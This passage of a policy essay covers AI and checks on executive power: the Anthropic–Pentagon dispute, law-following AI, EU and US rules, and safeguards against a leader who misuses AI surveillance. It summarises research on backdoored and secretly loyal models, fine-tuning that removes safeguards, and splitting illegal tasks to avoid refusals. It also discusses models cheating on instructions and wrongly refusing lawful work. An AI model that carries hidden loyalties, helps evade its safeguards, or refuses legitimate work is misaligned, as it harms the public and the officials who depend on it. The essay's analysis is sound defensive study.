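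Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. He also complained in the interview, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that Anthropic bans the use of Claude for weapons development. But RedState, which sides with the Pentagon, reports that Anthropic had allowed this use.

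### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, so a company that can block lawful military acts has power over policy without answering to the public. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical technology reserves control over its lawful uses. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If he is right, the Pentagon had good reason to object, because officers can't wait for a supplier's permission in the middle of an attack.

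But refusing to supply something is different from vetoing its use. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so it could still have done everything the law allowed, only without Claude. The democratic argument justifies ending the contract, but is a much weaker defence of Hegseth's attempt to stop military contractors from buying Claude for non-military work.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court but disliked having to choose between the company and the Defense Department. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, the group's analyst Matthew Guariglia argues that a few powerful people at the military and an AI company should not decide in closed contract talks how much surveillance Americans face. He blames Congress for leaving the public to rely on the "whims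 of private companies". His point holds even if one approves of both of Anthropic's limits, because the company could drop them at any time.

Refusing was expensive, but Anthropic could afford it. The company told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But on 19 November it listed its shares on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company that sold mostly to the military might not have survived long enough to win in court.

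### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February orders. OpenAI says the contract allows "all lawful purposes" but rules out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI runs the models on its own cloud with its own safety software, and staff with security clearances stay involved. After criticism, it added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans. Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to allow all lawful uses in classified work a few days before OpenAI's announcement, according to Axios.

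In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". This may be unfair, because a company that runs the model itself can detect and stop misuse, which Anthropic could not do once it had delivered Claude. But OpenAI's limit on weapons depends largely on what existing law and Pentagon policy require, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning might also apply to OpenAI, since a supplier that can block a request can affect how the product works.

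Competition between suppliers makes refusal a weak check, because a leader who needs an AI model has to find only one willing supplier. By contrast, a single unit's refusal can stop a commander who needs all of his units. If five capable suppliers each have a 90 per cent chance of refusing an abusive contract, independently of one another, the chance that all five refuse is only 59 per cent (0.9^5). Raising that to 95 per cent would require each supplier to have about a 99 per cent chance of refusing.

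AI companies' decisions are not really independent, and employees may help spread a refusal. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* includes a brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity. Engineers who could leave for a competitor have some power over their employers, at least until AI can do their work, but they did not stop OpenAI from signing.

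### An AI that refuses

Refusal could also be built into the model, so that it still worked after the supplier had handed the model over. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should be designed to be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law for whoever gives them orders.

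O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, much as it does on companies. The agents would have to obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law, but they would not need rights. Older proposals required programmers to translate statutes into code, which O'Keefe and colleagues think is no longer necessary because current models can read ordinary legal language and reason about it.

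Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants the model to have. Anthropic is concerned that AI could replace the soldiers, officials and citizens whose cooperation power grabs have historically needed. It therefore wants Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with an illegitimate power grab, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether those involved are acting openly.

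The document covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. The public therefore can't assume that a military version would refuse the same things.

### Who decides what is lawful

When President Yoon of South Korea sent troops to stop lawmakers from voting, he broke a clear constitutional rule, so a law-following AI should have refused to help. Erdoğan mostly changed Turkey's laws before using them, so the same AI would have carried out his 2014 measure giving the justice minister control over judges' discipline. Under its constitution, Claude is meant to value checks and balances even where the law doesn't require them, so it might have refused. But a model trained by an American company would then have overruled a parliament that Turkish voters had elected.

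An AI that only follows the law still needs a way to settle disputes about what the law requires. If it defers to the government's lawyers, a leader can appoint lawyers who approve whatever he wants. If it relies on its own reading, its developer gains some of the power of a judge. If it waits for a court to rule, the answer could take years. It might work better for the AI to refuse clearly illegal orders and ask a named official to approve doubtful ones in writing. That official could then have to appear before a judge, as the acting head of ICE nearly did in Minnesota.

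Mistaken refusals would also make any such rule harder to keep. Suppose a department makes a million requests a day, ten of them illegal, and its AI refuses 99 per cent of illegal requests and 0.1 per cent of lawful ones. It would refuse about ten illegal requests and 1,000 lawful ones every day. Officials would mostly see the refusals as faults, as the CDC did, and a leader who wanted to remove them would have a respectable reason for doing so.

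A leader could try to avoid triggering refusals by dividing an illegal task among copies of a model. To plan an illegal arrest, he might ask one copy for an address, another for a travel schedule and a third for a staffing plan. Each request would look ordinary. Dividing a task this way can also fool human officials, but they gossip, and a clerk may work out what an order is for. Separate copies of a model could work out the purpose of their requests only if the system let them see one another's work.

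### Do current models refuse?

The evidence so far is mixed. Commercial models often refuse openly harmful requests, and the incident at the CDC shows that they sometimes refuse legitimate ones. But *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that AI models were much more likely than people to obey instructions to cheat outright. Participants told either a person or a model how to report the results of die rolls, and higher reported numbers earned more money. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' cheating but usually didn't eliminate it.

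Cheating at dice is very different from helping with a coup, and newer models may not behave the same way. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that a model will refuse whenever a decent official would. We also can't learn much from an experiment with a single request about how an AI would behave after working inside a ministry for months and receiving a slightly worse order each week.

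### Retraining or replacing the model

A leader whose AI refuses his orders can try to retrain it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that additional training on as few as ten examples removed most of the safeguards from a commercial model of the time. A government needs the supplier's permission or help to retrain a closed model, which is why Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act mattered. It can retrain an open model that it has downloaded without anyone's permission.

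Replacing a model can take months. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, and it used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites. Built-in refusal might therefore be most useful against a sudden coup, because a leader with only days to act must use the systems he already has, while one who plans for years can change suppliers first.

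Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections it recommends. It expects more from safeguards that no one person can switch off, such as technically enforced terms of service, and from buying military AI from several independent providers. Using several providers would help only if they all refused the same things. Otherwise, the leader could give a refusing provider's work to the others, as the Pentagon proposed to do with Anthropic's.

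### Hidden loyalties

A model could also appear to follow the law while secretly serving someone. Forethought calls this a secret loyalty and thinks the leaders of AI companies pose the greatest risk. In its scenario, a chief executive replaces his staff with obedient AI and orders it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models make their successors loyal too, and eventually some of these successors control military systems. Michael raised a similar concern in his memo, warning that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He had no evidence that it did, but a government that relies on a private company's model should worry about the possibility.

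Ordinary testing may not find such a loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. When the researchers trained the models against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour, some became better at recognising the real trigger and behaved well the rest of the time.

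Testers who don't know what triggers a model's betrayal can find it only by chance. If a model betrays its users in one situation out of ten million, a million randomly chosen tests have only about a 10 per cent chance of including such a situation. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude with prompts that imitate real tasks, and those prompts probably don't include a constitutional crisis.

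Access to a model's training data and internal workings can make it much easier for auditors to find a hidden goal. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. The researchers had planted the goal and the model was not trying to outwit experts, so a real conspirator might be harder to catch.

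Companies guard their training data closely, and governments would classify the data behind a military model. An auditor would need companies and governments to open their files. If the auditor worked for the president, the president could use the results to remove a company's hidden loyalty from a model and keep quiet about one that favoured him.

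## Laws for government use of AI, tested against a leader who resists them

A law could make the auditors of government AI report to a court or a legislature instead of the president. It could also forbid some uses, or make agencies ask permission first. By late 2026 the European Union had detailed bans with a large exception for national security. The United States relied mainly on instructions that a president can replace, and most of the stronger safeguards were still proposals.

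### Europe's bans and their exception

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and has banned the riskiest uses since February 2025. For example, nobody may use a personality profile alone to predict that a person will commit a crime, or build a face-recognition database by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack, and they normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority first. In an emergency they can start at once, but they must request permission within 24 hours and delete the data if it is refused.

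A leader could do a lot to his opponents without breaking these bans. The Act forbids software that infers people's political opinions from their faces or other biometric data, but not software that infers them from messages. Police can also match faces in recorded footage under looser rules. Most importantly, the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Viktor Orbán's government described its operation against the opposition party Tisza as counter-espionage, so it would have had a ready reason to claim the exclusion. A court could have rejected the claim, but only after learning about the operation.

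Hungary also challenged the Act openly. In March 2025 its parliament let police use face recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, a change aimed at the Budapest Pride march. Critics argued that this broke the Act, but the European Commission had not stopped it by the time of the march in June, when tens of thousands of people marched anyway.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) makes a more general criticism: the Act concentrates on particular uses, after developers have decided what a system can do, and pays too little attention to who controls the infrastructure. This matters here because an agency with a database for catching benefit fraud could quickly start using it to look up opposition organisers.

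### American rules that one signature can replace

Biden's October 2024 *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* set policy for AI in defence and intelligence. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, a framework published with it prohibited certain uses, including tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech.

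On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with his own, NSPM-11. Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that it also rescinded the associated guidance. Biden's rules had lasted just over 19 months, and Congress did not have to vote to remove them.

NSPM-11 prohibits using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. But EPIC complains that it gives agencies little information on how to protect people's rights.

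Nguyen and Horowitz, two former officials, assess the memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, points out that it does not settle whether the AI company, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits on surveillance. He wants Congress to write the ban into law. Horowitz, who worked on military AI policy at the Pentagon, finds that the memorandum keeps more of Biden's policy than the White House admits, since both hold human commanders responsible. But he questions whether anyone will trust this White House to carry it out.

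The memorandum also reduces the power of suppliers. It requires that no company be able to disable or materially change a deployed system without the government's approval. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), it orders agencies to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The rule against disabling systems makes sense in battle, but it also removes one of the few ways to shut off a system that a president doesn't control.

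The White House budget office issued separate guidance for civilian agencies in April 2025, replacing Biden's. It requires testing and human oversight when AI could seriously affect people's rights or safety. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive these requirements, and they do not apply to national security systems.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and fits on one page (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*). The companies promised to monitor their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also promised to bring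 in an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee all of this work.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. But the signatories left room for stronger measures, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

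However, the accord covers only how companies control their models, not what a government does with them. A company could pass every audit while an intelligence agency used the company's model to read the opposition's messages.

### An order twelve weeks before an election

Suppose a president is behind in the polls 84 days before an election. He orders the domestic intelligence agency to have its AI go through the messages, travel records and bank records of 500 opposition organisers. He wants a report each morning on who is wavering and what their party plans to do next. He calls this counter-espionage. The agency already holds most of the data, so he gets the first report the next day, and only 50 people know about the order.

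The table shows how the main safeguards would work in this case.

| Safeguard | Who must act | What they would know | How fast | Could the leader remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in a presidential memorandum | Officials who refuse | The order | At once | Yes, in a day |
| Ban in a statute | Officials who refuse, or victims who sue | Officials know the order; victims usually know nothing | At once for a refusal; months or years for a lawsuit | Not alone, but his lawyers can reinterpret it |
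| Approval by several people | The approvers | What the agency tells them | Hours or days | Only by replacing or bypassing them |
| Log copied to a court | The court's inspectors | Who searched for whom, but not why | A day, with automatic alerts | Easily before it exists, much less easily afterwards |
| 30-day limit on emergency powers | Nobody, unless legislators want to renew them | The official reason for the emergency | 30 days | Only with a majority in the legislature |
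| AI for courts and the opposition | Judges and party staff | Attacks on their own devices, and leaked records | Hours, once they have evidence | He can obstruct public funding, but not easily private purchases |
| Divided control of military AI | Officers who command the systems | The orders they receive | Minutes or hours | By appointing loyal officers |

If the country has only a ban, somebody has to find out that the president broke it. If each of the 50 insiders has a one in a thousand chance of exposing the violation in a year, as in the earlier example about leaks, the chance that any of them does so before the election is about 1 per cent.

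Public anger is a much quicker check when people can see the harm. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe how the British government used an algorithm in 2020 to grade students whose exams it had cancelled. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and the outcry forced the government to abandon it. Those students could compare their grades with what their teachers expected, but the 500 organisers would see nothing unusual.

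### What to ban, and who should approve

A ban would still make clear which orders officials, or an AI designed to follow the law, should refuse. It would work best if it named the people it protects. The president could try to evade a ban on monitoring "for political purposes" by claiming another purpose, as he does here. He would find it harder to evade a rule that no agency may use AI to analyse the communications of candidates, party staff or journalists for any reason without a court order.

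Some of the bans and controls that researchers propose would not help in this scenario. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggest barring AI from decisions that need human judgment, such as criminal sentencing and asylum. That ban would not cover the agency's AI, which only writes a report. Rozenshtein suggests requiring a human in the loop for critical decisions, but warns that this could become a rubber stamp. Here, human oversight would not prevent the monitoring, because the president wants it.

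Requiring people outside the president's control to approve the monitoring would help more. Forethought proposes this for military AI, where several senior officials would have to agree to an order and a court could perhaps veto it. For surveillance, the choice of approvers would matter more than their number. Suppose a president's appointee refuses an illegal request 10 per cent of the time and an independent judge refuses 70 per cent. If approvers decide independently and any one refusal is enough, three appointees stop 27 per cent of illegal requests (1 − 0.9^3), while one appointee and two judges stop 92 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3).

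This protection has a cost. If each of the three also wrongly refuses 5 per cent of lawful requests, the panel will stop many investigations of real spies:

| Rule for one appointee and two judges | Illegal requests stopped | Lawful requests wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one refusal is enough | 92% | 14% |
| Two refusals are needed | 53% | 0.7% |

A sensible law might therefore let any one panel member stop a search aimed at a candidate, but require two refusals to stop an ordinary one. It should also make the agency tell the panel what its AI can infer, so that members know what they are approving, unlike the Polish judges who unknowingly approved the use of Pegasus.

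The approvers should be able to refuse orders but not give them. Forethought considers training AI to follow a committee's interpretation of the law, but warns that the committee could stage a coup itself if widely deployed AI deferred to it completely. Three approvers who can only refuse orders are much less dangerous than such a committee.

### Logs attached to the data

The president could bypass the panel by not asking it. An outside log is the best protection against this, because a court would receive evidence without anyone having to decide to send it. If the system automatically alerted the court whenever someone searched for a candidate or a party's staff, inspectors could learn of the search within a day. Forethought also suggests designing AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup.

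The log should record access to the data as well as use of the model. Otherwise, the agency could copy the organisers' messages onto a separate computer and analyse them there with an openly available model. The agency can easily replace the model, but it still has to obtain the messages.

Inspectors who saw the alert would know which analyst had searched for the organisers, but not whether he had a good reason, so they would need the power to make the agency explain. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose independent oversight bodies with the power to subpoena testimony and records. Rozenshtein proposes an inspector general for AI with technical experts and access to classified systems, though he accepts that the agencies might capture such an inspector. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, this office would be safer outside the executive branch.

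Local governments could protect some data too. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want communities to have the power to refuse AI systems in their area. A city that used this power could keep its cameras out of a national system, and in most democracies a president can't dismiss a city council. But the agency would still have the phone and bank records.

### Emergency powers that end by themselves

The president might declare an emergency to get around the panel and the ban. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency lasts a year, and the president can renew it. To end it sooner, Congress normally needs enough votes to override his veto. Rozenshtein suggests that emergency declarations expire after 30 or 60 days unless renewed. If renewal required Congress's approval, an emergency would lapse unless a majority voted to extend it. The surveillance law Section 702 lapsed for lack of a majority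 in June 2026.

The length of the limit could decide whether it helps. If the president declares an emergency 50 days before the election, a 60-day limit would expire ten days after the vote. A 30-day limit would force legislators to decide 20 days before the vote, although the president would still have had a month of reports on the opposition.

Frightened legislators may renew the powers anyway. France's parliament voted six times to extend the state of emergency declared after the Paris attacks of November 2015, then wrote several of the emergency powers into ordinary law in 2017. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want emergency AI systems to shut down automatically, but the data those systems collect can outlast the emergency unless the law also requires agencies to delete it.

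### AI for courts and opposition parties

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the Forethought report, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds. She doubts they will automatically carry over to a world where AI does much of the work. She wants legislators, judges and investigative journalists, as well as the executive, to have access to the most advanced AI.

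In the scenario, such tools would help the opposition secure its phones and spot attempts to break into them. But they could not detect a search inside a government database, so they would be much more useful alongside an outside log.

Rozenshtein proposes giving courts access to AI experts and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Forethought goes further and wants people from several parties to have the same level of access as the head of state to any strategic capabilities that developers don't release publicly. These people would also need AI that the executive doesn't host, or the president might be able to read the opposition's questions.

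### If the leader loses

Suppose the president loses despite the monitoring and refuses to leave. Control of military AI would then matter most. Forethought suggests keeping the existing chain of command, with lower-ranking officers each in charge of a small group of autonomous weapons. A president would have to persuade many of these officers to obey him. Another design would let large groups of weapons act together only after several people approved the order.

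Forethought more tentatively suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could deal with a domestic uprising. This rule is attractive because it is simple and would keep soldiers, like those who hesitated in Seoul, involved in the decision. But it needs careful testing, because a president might claim that the crowd outside his palace included foreign fighters, and the weapons would need a way to assess that claim.

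### Would divided control lose a war?

A country with all these safeguards might react too slowly to an enemy without them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warns that if governments adopt AI too slowly, criminals and hostile states could outmaneuver them. Rozenshtein imagines a foreign probe of the electrical grid that American AI detects in 30 milliseconds and answers within about three minutes by disrupting the attacker's military networks, which is too fast for any committee to approve the response first.

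But most decisions that threaten an election are much slower. The president in the scenario has 84 days, so waiting a day for the panel would do the country little harm even if the organisers really were spies. Urgent cases could follow Europe's rule for live face recognition, under which police can act first and ask for approval within 24 hours. For cyberattacks, the law could give advance approval for blocking them but require a human to decide whether to counterattack.

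The objection is stronger for the army. Saddam Hussein and Hafez al-Asad divided their forces to prevent coups, and their armies fought worse as a result. A democracy that divided control of its weapons to stop its own leader might weaken its army in a similar way. Giving each officer a small group of weapons would probably slow the army less than requiring several signatures, because armies already work that way. Forethought suggests requiring more approvals only when an order changes the strategic objective.

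### Would sharing AI spread dangerous capabilities?

Giving powerful AI to courts and opposition parties could also help terrorists or foreign spies get it. If each organisation holding a dangerous system had an independent 1 per cent chance of losing it to a thief in any year, the yearly risk of a theft would be 1 per cent with one holder, about 5 per cent with five, and about 63 per cent with 100 (1 − 0.99^100). Moving from one holder to five adds far less risk than making the system public, and it ends one person's exclusive access.

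Forethought makes a similar argument and recommends treating each capability differently. It would share tools for strategy and analysis widely, and give tools for finding software flaws first to the people who defend critical systems. It would not share weapons research widely, but would have several government bodies oversee that research. Opposition parties mostly need help with analysis and security, so the objection is weak against giving them that help. It is stronger against giving every branch of government unrestricted access to the most dangerous models.

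### Safeguards that cannot wait

A president who already has the monitoring system can veto a new ban and tell his agencies not to install an outside log. He can also choose the software that controls the army's weapons and the officers who command those weapons. So the ban, the log, the independent approvers, the limits on emergency powers and the military command structure need to be in place before he gains these AI capabilities. The log is especially urgent because a court can't recover records that a system never made.

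Providing AI to courts, parties and newspapers can wait somewhat longer, since they can buy much of it themselves, but only while companies are still free to sell to them.

Rozenshtein finds it very hard to imagine a veto-proof majority for limits on the president, and thinks both parties want presidential power when they hold the presidency. But in January 2021 Congress overrode Trump's veto of the annual defence bill, which members of both parties considered too important to lose. Nguyen wants Congress to put the surveillance ban and the accountability rules into defence and intelligence bills.

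An agreement could also be easier to reach if Congress passed limits that begin when the next president takes office in January 2029. Forethought argues that even powerful leaders have reason to support protections while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. Neither party could be sure which of them the limits would restrain, and the sitting president would give up none of his powers. But the limits would do nothing about any AI that the government acquired and used before then.
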